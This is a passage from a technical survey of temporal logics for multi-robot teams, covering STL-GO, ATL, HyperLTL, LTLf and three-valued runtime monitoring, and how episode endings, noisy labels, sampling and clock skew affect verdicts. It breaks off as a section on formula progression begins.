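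Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that LTL could express such tasks by enumerating nodes and edges, but they argue that the formula would be too long and the automaton exponentially larger. The formula would clearly be longer, but length alone does not enlarge the smallest deterministic automaton, which is the same for any two formulas satisfied by the same traces. Their method saves computation because the graph is sparse. They solve a separate problem for each agent, with a size exponential only in the number of that agent's neighbours, and the running time grows linearly with team size.

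GTL uses one graph, whereas a team of robots usually has several. Robot 1 may see robot 2 on camera but have no radio contact with it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, introduced a logic for this case, Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators. It builds on signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL's operators with time bounds and conditions on real-valued quantities such as distance. STL-GO adds two operators:

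- In counts the edges that lead to an agent from agents satisfying a formula φ, and is true if the count lies in a given interval.
- Out does the same for edges that lead from the agent to others.

Both operators can count only edges whose weight, such as a distance or signal strength, lies in a given range. Both also specify whether the count requirement must hold in at least one of several graphs or in all of them. Two further operators, FA and EX, express that a formula holds for every agent or for some agent.

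The requirement "every robot always has at least two radio neighbours that satisfy φ" is then a single In-formula inside FA and G. For ten robots whose links change over time, the direct LTL version lists 36 pairs of possible neighbours for each robot, or 360 in all. Adding a camera network as an alternative doubles the list. Zhao and colleagues note that "and" and "or" could replace the choice between graphs, so the benefit of that choice is shorter formulas.

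The In operator counts edges rather than neighbours, so one neighbour with two radio links satisfies "at least two" if the graph allows several edges between the same agents. Edges are counted separately in each graph. A robot with one radio link and one camera link therefore fails "at least two in some graph", because it has only one link in each.

STL-GO is less concise for requirements on chains of agents. For example, a message may have to travel from robot 1 to a base station through robots that all stay within signal coverage, over a total distance of at most 20 metres. An older logic, STREL, has a "reach" operator for this. Zhao and colleagues list such properties among those that STL-GO can express, but their general translation is a disjunction over every permitted path, the same kind of enumeration that makes LTL formulas long. STL-GO cannot in general express requirements on averages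 over neighbours, but another logic, SaSTL, can.

In *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026) use the logic to plan a rescue mission in which locator drones find emergencies and assign rescuers to them. One requirement is that news of a detected emergency reach another drone within a time limit. The printed formula is true if, within that limit, some locator has a communication link to another locator or to a rescuer, even if it is not the locator that found the emergency. For example, if locator 1 detects an emergency while out of everyone's range, and locators 2 and 3 are in range of each other, the formula holds even though no other drone has received the news. A better formula uses the same locator on both sides of the implication, so that for every locator ℓ, if ℓ senses the emergency, then ℓ has a link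 within the time limit. This formula still shows only that ℓ could have sent a message, not that it did.

Paul and colleagues contrast STL-GO with capability temporal logic (CaTL), which combines temporal logic with task allocation, routing and resource constraints for teams whose members have different skills. A typical capability requirement is that two robots with grippers and one with a camera are at the loading bay at the same time. If six robots have grippers and four others have cameras, a plain LTL formula has to list 60 possible groups (15 pairs of gripper robots × 4 camera robots).

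A robot that evaluates a team formula during the mission may not know what all its neighbours are doing. Zhao and colleagues give each agent its own monitor, which outputs "true", "false" or "undetermined". For example, if at least two of a robot's four neighbours must satisfy φ, the monitor outputs "true" when the robot knows that two do, "false" when it knows that three do not, and "undetermined" when it knows only that one does and one does not. The method assumes that every agent knows all the graphs, which Zhao and colleagues consider reasonable for networks that change slowly. This is a strong assumption for moving robots, because a graph of distances already contains much of the information about where they all are.

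### What one robot can guarantee against another

All these formulas describe trajectories, regardless of which policies produce them. A different kind of claim concerns what an agent could achieve if the others behaved differently.

Suppose robot 1 meets robot 2 in a two-lane corridor. At each attempt, both robots choose a lane at the same time, and robot 1 gets past only if they choose different lanes. Otherwise both back up and try again. Let "pass" mean that robot 1 has got past robot 2.

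If robot 1 always goes left and robot 2 always goes right, every trajectory of this joint policy satisfies F pass. This does not show that robot 1 will get through regardless of its partner. If a robot that always goes left replaces robot 2, robot 1 never gets through.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) expresses the stronger claim. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F pass means that robot 1 has a policy that makes F pass true whatever robot 2 does. This is false for deterministic policies. Even if robot 1's policy remembers all earlier attempts, that history determines its lane at each attempt, so some behaviour of robot 2 picks the same lane every time. The formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G ¬pass, which means that robot 2 can guarantee a blockade, is also false for deterministic policies, because robot 1 might pick the other lane at the first attempt. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F pass, which lets the robots cooperate, is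 true.

The result changes if robot 1 chooses its lane by tossing a fair coin at each attempt. The lanes then differ with probability 1/2 whatever robot 2 chooses, so the probability of still being stuck halves at every attempt, as it does for the robot that hesitates in front of the switch. F pass therefore holds with probability 1 against every policy of robot 2, though not on every possible trajectory. Probabilistic versions of ATL can express this guarantee.

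| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | F pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Always right | True on every trajectory |
| Always left | Always left | False on every trajectory |
| Any deterministic policy | A blocker that matches it | False on every trajectory |
| Fair coin at each attempt | Any policy that cannot see the coin | True with probability 1 |

The guarantee holds only if robot 2 chooses without knowing the result of the toss. Two robots that run the same random-number generator from the same seed could pick matching lanes forever. The guarantee also depends on how a learned policy selects its actions. Suppose a network gives the left lane probability 0.51 and the right lane 0.49. If robot 1 samples its lane from these probabilities, it eventually gets past any blocker with probability 1. If it always takes the more probable lane, as deployed policies often do, the policy is deterministic and a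 blocker can hold it up forever.

ATL accounts for every behaviour of the other agents, including behaviour that serves none of their goals. Adalat and colleagues consider this too conservative when the other agents have their own objectives, and instead look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no agent can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy. An agent's payoff is the probability of the outcome it wants, and *exploitability* is the largest gain any one agent could make by deviating.

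Whether "robot 1 left, robot 2 right" is an equilibrium depends on robot 2's goal. If its goal is for robot 1 to pass, neither robot can raise its payoff by switching lanes, and the exploitability is 0. If its goal is to block robot 1, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching lanes, so the exploitability is 1, the highest possible value. The formula F pass has satisfaction probability 1 in both cases. An equilibrium claim is therefore reliable only if the agents' goals are known correctly. A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains only when one agent changes its policy alone, so two agents might still gain by changing their policies together.

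### Requirements that compare trajectories

Some requirements concern the whole set of traces a joint policy can produce, so they can't be checked on one trace alone. Suppose two robots often meet at a crossing, and the designer wants the joint policy to treat them equally. Robot 1 goes first in trace A, and robot 2 goes first in trace B. Neither trace is unfair by itself. A joint policy that produces both traces may be fair, but one that produces only A is not.

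No LTL formula can hold on every trajectory of the fair policy and fail on a trajectory of the unfair one. The fair policy produces trajectories A and B, so any formula that holds on all its trajectories also holds on A, the only trajectory the unfair policy produces.

Requirements of this kind are *hyperproperties*. Whereas an ordinary property is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it can accept or reject the whole collection that a system produces. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses many of them by quantifying over traces. With x1 and x2 for "robot 1 is in the crossing" and "robot 2 is in the crossing", one version of equal treatment is

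∀π ∃π′ G((x1 in π ↔ x2 in π′) ∧ (x2 in π ↔ x1 in π′)),

where ↔ means "exactly when". For every trace π that the joint policy can produce, there must be another, π′, on which the robots have exchanged roles. The formula ignores frequencies, so it still holds if robot 1 goes first 99 times out of 100. To rule that out, the designer has to compare the probabilities of the two outcomes, which are also facts about the whole joint policy.

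HyperLTL can also specify team behavior if each agent's path is treated as a separate trace. Its propositions are Boolean, however, so a condition on the distance between two agents on a grid has to list pairs of cells. Paul and colleagues compared HyperLTL with STL-GO on a mission in which a firefighter puts out fires and a medic rescues victims while the two stay within communication range. On a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of cells, the HyperLTL version produced about 355,000 constraints for an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. The STL-GO version produced 2,400. When they translated both into mixed-integer programs instead, STL-GO produced more constraints, about 388,000 against 356,000, but was still faster, at 1.96 seconds against 4.47.

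## What an episode of finite length can settle

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but every test ends. If the robots would have kept working after the recording stopped, the episode is the beginning of a longer, unobserved trace. If someone switches them off at the end and starts a fresh run, the episode is the whole trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) stress this difference in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. Finite-trace logics such as LTLf describe completed traces, whereas a monitor records a finite part of an infinite behaviour. A persistence formula can receive different verdicts on the same log under the two readings.

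### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, evaluate an LTL formula on a finite trace u by considering every infinite trace that begins with u:

- The verdict is *satisfied* if all of these traces satisfy the formula. In that case u is a *good prefix*.
- The verdict is *violated* if none of them does. In that case u is a *bad prefix*.
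- Otherwise the verdict is *undecided*.

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, because every extension of a good prefix is good and every extension of a bad prefix is bad. On the recorded trajectory of the two robots, (¬d) U s is satisfied from step 2 and F g1 from step 6. G(g2 → G g2) is undecided up to step 5 and violated from step 6, when robot 2 leaves its goal. G ¬c is still undecided when the recording stops.

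Amjad and colleagues argue that "undecided" is the absence of a truth value, not a third truth value. This matters when an engineer combines formulas. Suppose one rule says that robot 1 must arrive strictly first, (¬g2) U (g1 ∧ ¬g2), and another says the same of robot 2, (¬g1) U (g2 ∧ ¬g1). Each rule is undecided until a robot arrives, but their conjunction is violated from the start because no trace satisfies both. By contrast, F g1 and F g2 are both undecided at the start, and so is their conjunction. The separate verdicts do not determine the combined one, so a tool has to evaluate the whole specification.

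### Verdicts that never come

A formula's class in the Manna and Pnueli hierarchy limits which final verdicts it can receive. The table shows these limits using a grading by Peled and Havelund, which *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) restates for LTL. In the second column, "always" means that every infinite trace satisfying the formula has a good prefix, "sometimes" that only some do, and "never" that none does. The third column applies the same grades to violating traces and bad prefixes. Here p and q are different atomic propositions.

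| Formula | Satisfaction shows in finite time | Violation shows in finite time | If the verdict stays undecided forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | always | never | the formula is false |
| G p | never | always | the formula is true |
| p U q | always | sometimes | the formula is false |
| p W q | sometimes | always | the formula is true |
| G(p → F q) | never | never | it may be either |
| G F p | never | never | it may be either |
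| F G p | never | never | it may be either |

The "sometimes" entries are due to the trace where p holds forever and q never does. This trace violates p U q and satisfies p W q, but no finite part of it is enough to show either.

The last column shows why a long record without a verdict is informative for only some formulas. If G ¬c is still undecided after a million steps, the robots have gone that long without a collision, which is at least some evidence for the formula. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, introduces a four-valued semantics that splits "undecided" into "will possibly violate" and "will possibly conform". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls these verdicts "presumably false" and "presumably true". F g1 is presumably false as long as g1 has not occurred, and G ¬c is presumably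 true as long as there has been no collision, but both verdicts are inconclusive.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no extension of it can produce a final verdict, and a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix. Every prefix is ugly for G F p. To see how common non-monitorable formulas are, the group built monitors for 97 usable LTL formulas from the collection behind the specification patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. For 43 of them (44, according to a later passage), the monitor had a single state and could only output "undecided". All the others were monitorable.

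Monitorability is a weak guarantee. G ¬c ∧ F G g2 is monitorable under this definition because a collision could still violate it at any time. But the monitor tests only the collision half, so robot 2 may come and go forever without triggering a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* shows that a similar formula, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under several others.

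These verdicts assume that any label can follow any other. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes classical monitoring as the special case in which the system model permits every event at every step. A more specific model rules out some continuations, so a finite episode can settle more formulas. If a latch locks robot 2 in place when it arrives, the first step with g2 settles F G g2, provided that the latch works.

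If the simulator and the joint policy are both deterministic, a finite episode can also settle persistence. Suppose the complete joint state, including velocities and any memory in the networks, is the same at step 40 as at step 25. Then steps 25 to 39 repeat forever, and the log determines whether F G g2 and G F g2 hold. Bauer and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion from observed states, which usually contain only a few variables of interest. In the example, steps 0 and 1 both have the empty label, but robot 1 is on the switch at step 2, so the repeated label does not mean the run is looping.

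### The episode as the whole trace

LTLf avoids undecided verdicts by treating the last recorded step as the end of time. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, keep the syntax of LTL and change two truth conditions. With "last" for the final step of the trace:

- X φ holds at step i exactly when i < last and φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i exactly when ψ holds at some step k with i ≤ k ≤ last, and φ holds at every step from i up to k − 1.

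F and G are still defined in terms of U, so they also cover only the steps up to the last one. Every formula is then either true or false of every episode. Adalat and colleagues choose LTLf for this reason, since reinforcement learning agents usually train and run in episodes. In their setting, a limit of H transitions gives a trace of at most H + 1 labels, so the eight-step trace of the two robots contains seven transitions.

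In LTLf, recurrence (G F p) and persistence (F G p) are equivalent. Both hold exactly when p holds at the last step, regardless of what happens earlier. G F p requires that for every step i, p holds at some step k with i ≤ k ≤ last. When i = last, k must also be last, so p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, k = last works for every i. F G p requires p to hold from some step i through the last step, so p must again hold at the last step. Conversely, if p holds there, i = last satisfies the formula.

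In the example, F G(g1 ∧ g2) is true of the eight-step trace because both robots are at their goals at step 7. They have been there together for one step. If the recording stops one step earlier, the formula is false because robot 2 is away from its goal. G F(g1 ∧ g2) changes in the same way. For robot 2 alone, F G g2 is true if the recording stops after step 5, false after step 6 and true again after step 7.

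Response formulas remain meaningful on finite episodes, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. G(s → F d) requires every step on the switch to coincide with a passage or be followed by one before the episode ends. A step on the switch shortly before the end can still make the formula false only because there was no time left to respond.

The new condition for X also breaks some equivalences, such as the one between G(g1 → G g1) and G(g1 → X g1). In LTLf the second formula is false of every episode that ends with robot 1 at its goal, since X g1 is false at the last step. A correct version is G(g1 → ¬X ¬g1), which requires that whenever g1 holds, it also holds at the next step if there is one. An engineer who reuses a formula from an LTL catalogue should therefore check every X in it.

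### Deadlines, minimum stays and shares of time

Neither semantics can establish persistence from an episode, so engineers often replace it with a property they can test on an episode, though each replacement changes what the specification requires.

A **deadline** turns "eventually" into "within D steps". *Runtime Verification* writes this as F≤D p, short for p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ X^D p. Once the record reaches step D, the formula is either satisfied or violated. In the example, the same robot behavior satisfies F≤6 g1 and violates F≤5 g1. A robot that arrives one step late counts the same as one that never arrives, so D should come from the task, not from the length of the simulation.

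Deadlines also help with recurrence. G F≤D p requires a visit in every window of D + 1 steps, so D + 1 consecutive steps without p are an observable violation. The formula is stricter than G F p. Under LTLf, the episode's last window shrinks to a single step, so the formula again requires p at the last step. Three-valued monitoring instead leaves unfinished windows undecided.

A **minimum stay** of k steps replaces "forever" with a fixed duration. For k = 3 the formula is F(p ∧ X p ∧ X X p). In the example, the formula is false under LTLf when p is g1 ∧ g2, because both robots are at their goals in only one recorded step. It's also false for g2 alone, since robot 2 stays for two steps, leaves and comes back. With k = 2 the formula is true for g2 even though robot 2 leaves, because a minimum stay lets a robot leave once it has stayed long enough.

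The choice of formula for the minimum stay also matters on a finite trace. *Runtime Verification* defines "always for D steps", G≤D p, as ¬F≤D ¬p. With this definition, F G≤2 p requires a stay of three steps on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it is true whenever p holds at the last step, because steps beyond the end cannot violate it. This brings back the collapse that the minimum stay was meant to avoid.

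A deadline can enforce a requirement that the robots stay until the end of the episode. Under LTLf, F≤D G p requires them to arrive by step D and remain through the last step. With 200 transitions and D = 150, this tests a stay of at least 51 steps, but not whether the robots remain after step 200.

The **share of time** in a region allows for short departures. Robot 2 is at its goal in three of the eight steps, or 37.5 per cent. Counted from its first arrival at step 4, the share is 75 per cent. The first figure includes the steps before arrival, so a slow robot that reaches its goal and stays there may score lower than a fast one that keeps leaving.

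Even over an infinite run, the share of steps that robot 2 spends at its goal is not an exact substitute for the formulas. If robot 2 is at its goal only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, G F g2 is true but the share tends to zero. If it is away from its goal only at those steps, the share tends to 100 per cent but F G g2 is false.

A plain share also ignores order. Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives*, propose a measure that counts sequences. They consider infinite paths that consist of a finite beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. For a short sequence of labels v, the *long-run visit proportion* is

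(number of occurrences of v in one cycle × length of v) / length of the cycle,

where the number of occurrences is the largest number that do not overlap. In their example, a robot has to gather data, recharge and upload infinitely often, and should preferably go from recharging straight to gathering. Two routes satisfy the LTL formula with cycles of 11 steps and visit every location equally often. The sequence "recharge, transit, gather" occurs once per cycle on one route and twice on the other, so the proportions are 3/11 and 6/11. Huang and colleagues' planner can aim for a chosen proportion, within a tolerance, while satisfying the formula and a cost limit.

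The definition is too permissive when a step in the sequence has an empty label, as the transit step does. A step matches when all its required propositions hold, so a step that requires none always matches. If the map allowed it, a robot that uploads between recharging and gathering would also match the sequence, although the example is meant to discourage that detour.

The larger obstacle for learned policies is that they may have no repeating cycle. A planner constructs a cycle that will repeat, but a policy that samples its actions may never repeat one exactly. An episode shows only the share of recorded steps on which a condition holds. Persistence can be computed from a finite Markov chain of the whole system, if one is available, because the chain also describes what happens after the recording stops.

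### Timeouts, early stops and padding

Suppose both robots have to reach their goals at the same time without colliding first, (¬c) U (g1 ∧ g2). Of 1,000 episodes, 900 succeed, 40 end in a collision and 60 reach the time limit with neither. Under LTLf the 60 timeouts are failures, and the success rate is 90 per cent. Under three-valued monitoring, 900 episodes are satisfied, 40 violated and 60 undecided. If the undecided runs had continued, between 90 and 96 per cent of the 1,000 would have succeeded. Dropping the timeouts gives 900 out of 940, or 95.7 per cent. That figure is the hardest to defend, because dropping timeouts tends to remove the episodes in which the robots block each other in the doorway.

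Counting a timeout as a failure is right if the task has a deadline and the time limit equals it. If the limit exists only to save computing time, an episode that times out before p holds leaves F p undecided, and a longer limit could change the result.

Stopping an episode early can make persistence true in the trace even if the agents would later leave the goal. Adalat and colleagues note that training episodes commonly end as soon as the agents reach the goal or fail irrecoverably. If a simulator stops at the first step where p holds, then p holds at the last step of every successful episode. Under LTLf, F p, G F p and F G p then have the same truth value in every episode, so a test of persistence adds nothing to a test of visitation. If the simulator in the example had stopped when robot 2 first arrived, the trace would have ended at step 4 with F G g2 true and would not have included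 the robot's departure at step 6.

Testing whether robots stay at their destination requires keeping the simulator running after they arrive. The policy may behave badly during this time if every training episode ended on arrival, because the networks were never trained on what to do next.

Some tools require infinite traces or traces of equal length, so users often pad a trace by repeating its last label. This is accurate if the robots stop and stay where they are, but otherwise it adds behavior that never occurred. Padding the eight-step trace to 100 steps raises the share of time with both robots at their goals from 1/8 to 93/100. The table compares four treatments of the same trace.

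| Requirement | LTLf | Last label repeated forever | Empty label repeated forever | Three-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F g1 | true | true | true | satisfied |
| G ¬c | true | true | true | undecided |
| F G(g1 ∧ g2) | true | true | false | undecided |
| Both at their goals for three consecutive steps | false | true | false | undecided |
| G(g1 → X g1) | false | true | false | undecided |

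De Giacomo and Vardi's translation from LTLf to LTL is a safer way to use tools built for infinite traces. It adds a proposition, Tail, that is true at every recorded step and false forever afterwards. The translation replaces X φ with X(Tail ∧ φ) and φ U ψ with φ U (Tail ∧ ψ), and does the same inside φ and ψ. The labels on the padded steps can then no longer affect the result.

A paper that reports a success rate for a temporal formula therefore also needs to state when episodes end, how timeouts count, and what the evaluation assumes about the steps after the end. Otherwise, if F G(g1 ∧ g2) is reported to hold in 90 per cent of episodes, readers can't tell whether the robots stayed at their goals for hundreds of steps or the simulator stopped the moment they arrived.

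## Checking one trajectory: labels, automata and robustness

Once an engineer has chosen a formula and decided how to treat the end of the episode, a program can check a trajectory automatically. It applies the labelling function to every recorded state and passes the labels to an automaton, which outputs the verdict. The labels are the automaton's only input, so wrong labels can produce a wrong verdict even if the automaton is correct for the formula.

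### From positions to labels

In a simulator, most labels come from thresholds on the state. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) defines every atomic proposition by a function g, and the proposition is true in a state s exactly when g(s) > 0. For "robot 2 is at its goal", g(s) could be 0.5 minus robot 2's distance from the centre of its goal, in metres. On a real robot, the position is an estimate. A proposition such as "the robot is holding the right parcel" has no obvious g, so a trained detector has to supply the label from camera images.

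*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) lists sensor noise, modelling errors, partial observability and insufficient data as causes of wrong labels. In its example, an agent must dig up gold and then go to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it heads for the depot too early and fails. A checker that takes its labels from the agent's detector would record that run as a success.

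Even a small error rate matters because an episode has many steps. Suppose a detector wrongly reports p in 0.5 per cent of the steps where p is false, independently at each step. In a 200-step episode where p never holds, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. One false report satisfies F p, so a joint policy under which robot 2 never reaches its goal would pass the visitation test in about 63 per cent of episodes. Bringing that below 1 per cent requires a false-report rate of at most about one in 20,000 steps.

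The next table assumes that the detector also misses p in 0.5 per cent of the steps where p is true.

| Formula | What really happens in the 200 steps | What makes the verdict wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | p never holds | one false report | 63% |
| G ¬c | no collision | one false report | 63% |
| G(p → G p) | the robot arrives halfway through and stays | a false report before arrival or a miss after it | about 63% |
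| p at each of the last 50 steps | the robot is there throughout | one miss | 22% |
| F G p under LTLf | anything | a wrong label at the last step | 0.5% |

Persistence looks least sensitive to labelling errors only because its LTLf version depends on a single label. A test that requires an agent to stay for several steps is much more sensitive. For G ¬c, a falsely reported collision at least prompts someone to check the recording. A missed collision is worse because the episode passes and nobody checks it.

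A single report is also less reliable when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both at a machine and away from one. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, it reports 198 of the 200 real visits and adds 106 false reports from the other cells, so only 65 per cent of its reports of a machine are correct. The grid has just one office, so for an equally accurate office detector the figure would be 48 per cent.

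One remedy is to require three reports in a row, F(p ∧ X p ∧ X X p). If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false visit in 200 steps from 63 per cent to about 0.0025 per cent, although the formula also ignores real visits of one or two steps. But detector errors are often not independent. A robot parked in bad light sends the same misleading image at every step, and a false report that lasts ten steps still satisfies the formula.

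Parac and colleagues keep the probability instead of rounding it to true or false. If two reports of a visit are each right with probability 0.65 and their errors are independent, the probability of at least one visit is 1 − 0.35², or about 88 per cent. This method also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it too fails for the parked robot.

### Events between samples

A correct labelling function can still miss an event that begins and ends between two recorded states. Suppose a logger records the positions of two drones 20 times a second. If they fly head-on at 10 metres per second each, they come one metre closer between samples. If a collision means that their centres are less than 0.4 metres apart, they pass through the collision zone in 0.8 metres of relative motion, so the collision can fall entirely between two samples. The trace then contains no c, and G ¬c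 holds on it.

Sampling errors can cause false alarms or wrong passes, depending on the formula. A missed visit makes F p false, which is a false alarm, while a missed collision makes G ¬c pass wrongly. The door rule (¬d) U s also passes wrongly if robot 2 goes through the doorway between two samples before robot 1 reaches the switch.

For distances, a safety margin solves the problem. Let v be the highest speed at which two robots can approach each other and Δ the time between samples. Every moment lies within Δ/2 of some sample, so the distance is never more than vΔ/2 below the smallest recorded distance. For the drones, this is 20 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.5 metres. Requiring at least 0.9 metres at every sample therefore guarantees at least 0.4 metres at all times between samples. In a simulator it is simpler to have the physics engine log every contact, including those between steps.

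### Clocks that disagree

Real robots usually keep separate logs, each with its own clock. Suppose robot 1's log shows it reaching the switch at 12.30 seconds, and robot 2's log shows it entering the doorway at 12.42. If the clocks can differ by up to 0.2 seconds, robot 2 may have entered the doorway before robot 1 reached the switch.

*Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) models this with a bound ε on the difference between any two clocks, which a synchronisation protocol such as NTP maintains. Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024) use such a bound to define a verdict in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*. Events in the same log keep their order, but the order of events in different logs is certain only if their timestamps are at least ε apart. The monitor checks the formula against every timing consistent with the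 timestamps and ε. It outputs "true" if the formula holds under all of them, "false" if it holds under none, and "?" otherwise.

The events are 0.12 seconds apart, so the strict door rule (¬d) U (s ∧ ¬d) gets "?" with ε = 0.2 seconds and "true" with ε = 0.1 seconds. Better clocks or a message between the robots can resolve this "?". If robot 1 sends a signal from the switch and robot 2 enters only after receiving it, the logs establish the order without any clock. Recording for longer cannot resolve this "?", though it can resolve an undecided verdict on an unfinished run.

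Considering all timings takes a lot of computation. Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested an exact monitor based on an SMT solver on one second of simulated drone flight sampled at 20 Hz. The runs that finished took between 2.65 and 322 seconds, but those with four drones and ε of 0.2 seconds or more exceeded the six-minute limit. The fastest version of their approximate monitor took at most 16 milliseconds. It allows some combinations of events that no real set of clocks could produce, so its "true" and "false" outputs are reliable but it outputs "?" more often. On random traces with the requirement that q follow every p within one time unit, it output "?" for 69 per cent of the violations, although the exact monitor could decide them.

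The drone formula in these tests requires only that the distance between two drones be greater than zero, so drones violate it only if their centres coincide. That is enough for measuring running time, but a real separation requirement has to include the drones' size and the margin for sampling.

### A monitor with five states

With the labels in order, the checker needs a machine that reads them. Take the requirement that robot 2 stay out of the doorway until robot 1 has stood on the switch, and that robot 2 reach its goal:

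((¬d) U s) ∧ F g2.

A monitor for this formula has to remember only which parts are still open, and five states are enough.

| State | Still open | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | (¬d) U s and F g2 | s and g2: satisfied. s without g2: C. d without s: violated. g2 without s or d: B. Otherwise: A |
| B | (¬d) U s | s: satisfied. d without s: violated. Otherwise: B |
| C | F g2 | g2: satisfied. Otherwise: C |
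| Satisfied | nothing | Satisfied |
| Violated | – | Violated |

On the recorded trajectory of the two robots, the monitor moves as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | { } | { } | {s} | {s, d} | {s, g2} | {g2} | {g1} | {g1, g2} |
| State after reading it | A | A | C | C | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The verdict is final at step 4 because no label can move the automaton out of the "satisfied" state. Robot 2 leaves its goal at step 6, but the formula requires only one visit.

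State B helps find labelling errors. A monitor in state B has read a g2 with no d before it, but in this building robot 2 has to pass through the doorway to reach its goal. Either the detector reported g2 wrongly or the log missed the passage.

A wrong label can also affect all later states, because each automaton state depends on the one before. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes how such errors carry over into later predictions when an automaton tracks an agent's progress. How long the error lasts depends on the automaton. In state C, a single false positive for g2 moves the automaton permanently to "satisfied". The LTLf automaton for F G g2 only stores whether g2 held at the latest step, so it recovers at the next correct label.

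For a general LTL formula φ, a program can build the monitor automatically. *Runtime Verification* defines the result as a Moore machine, a finite automaton whose output depends only on its current state. The outputs are "true", "false" and "?". *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) outlines the usual construction, which works like this:

1. Translate both φ and ¬φ into nondeterministic Büchi automata.
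2. In each automaton, delete the states from which it can no longer accept any infinite trace.
3. Make each automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in.
4. Run both on the same labels. When the automaton for φ has no possible state left, the verdict is "violated". When the automaton for ¬φ has none left, it is "satisfied". Until then it is undecided.
5. Merge states that give the same outputs on every continuation.

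An LTLf formula is usually translated into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which accepts or rejects the trajectory when the episode ends. For the formula above, the DFA has the same five states, and only "satisfied" is accepting. For G ¬c, the DFA and the monitor each have one state for "no collision so far" and one for "collision". The first state is accepting in the DFA but undecided in the monitor.

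### Several agents and the size of a monitor

When each agent has its own formula, one automaton per formula can read the same joint labels. Adalat and colleagues combine these automata into a composite automaton whose state is the list of their individual states, and record acceptance separately for each agent. At the end of an episode, the list shows which agents met their requirements.

The number of possible combinations of monitor states grows quickly, though many never occur. Suppose ten robots have to visit their goals in any order, F g1 ∧ … ∧ F g10. The composite automaton has to track which robots have arrived, so it has 2^10 = 1,024 states. If the robots have to arrive in a fixed order, nine until-formulas express this, each with a three-state monitor. That gives 3^9 = 19,683 combinations, but merging equivalent states leaves only 11: nine for the number of robots that have arrived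 so far, plus "satisfied" and "violated".

A program can check a finished log by running ten two-state monitors side by side and storing ten bits, without building their product. The product is useful when the engineer wants the earliest possible verdict on the whole specification. For example, it can reveal that two rules contradict each other while each is still undecided on its own.

In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because steps 1 and 3 of the construction can each increase the size exponentially. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives this bound for LTL monitors. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give the same kind of worst case for building a DFA from an LTLf formula in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*.

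The automaton can be much larger than the formula when a requirement counts back from the end of the episode. "Robot 1 was on the switch exactly ten steps before the last step" is a short LTLf formula. Because any step could be the last, the automaton has to store the value of s for the latest 11 steps, which takes 2^11 = 2,048 states. The doubly exponential case arises when the trace consists of blocks of n true-or-false labels and the last block must repeat an earlier one. The automaton then has to record which of the 2^n possible blocks have occurred, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of blocks. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion.

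Requirements for robots rarely have this form. Most of them depend on a few facts, such as whether s has occurred yet. The evidence from tools agrees:

- *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) notes that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice.
- *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites experiments in which minimal DFAs were orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic automata that tools built from the same formulas, although the theoretical limits suggest the opposite.
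- In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), 30 of 1,145 competition benchmarks, or 2.6 per cent, ran out of time while the tool was building automata. The limit was 300 seconds.
- *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) classified the 97 usable formulas from the specification-pattern collection in 0.07 seconds altogether. It disagreed with an earlier classification by hand on one formula, and the monitor for that formula confirmed the tool's result.

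The competition benchmarks are specifications for synthesising controllers and are often much longer than a requirement for two robots. Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools build automata for typical objectives in milliseconds.

### Rewriting the formula instead

Formula progression checks a trace without building an automaton first. After each label, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) gives the rules. For a label ℓ:

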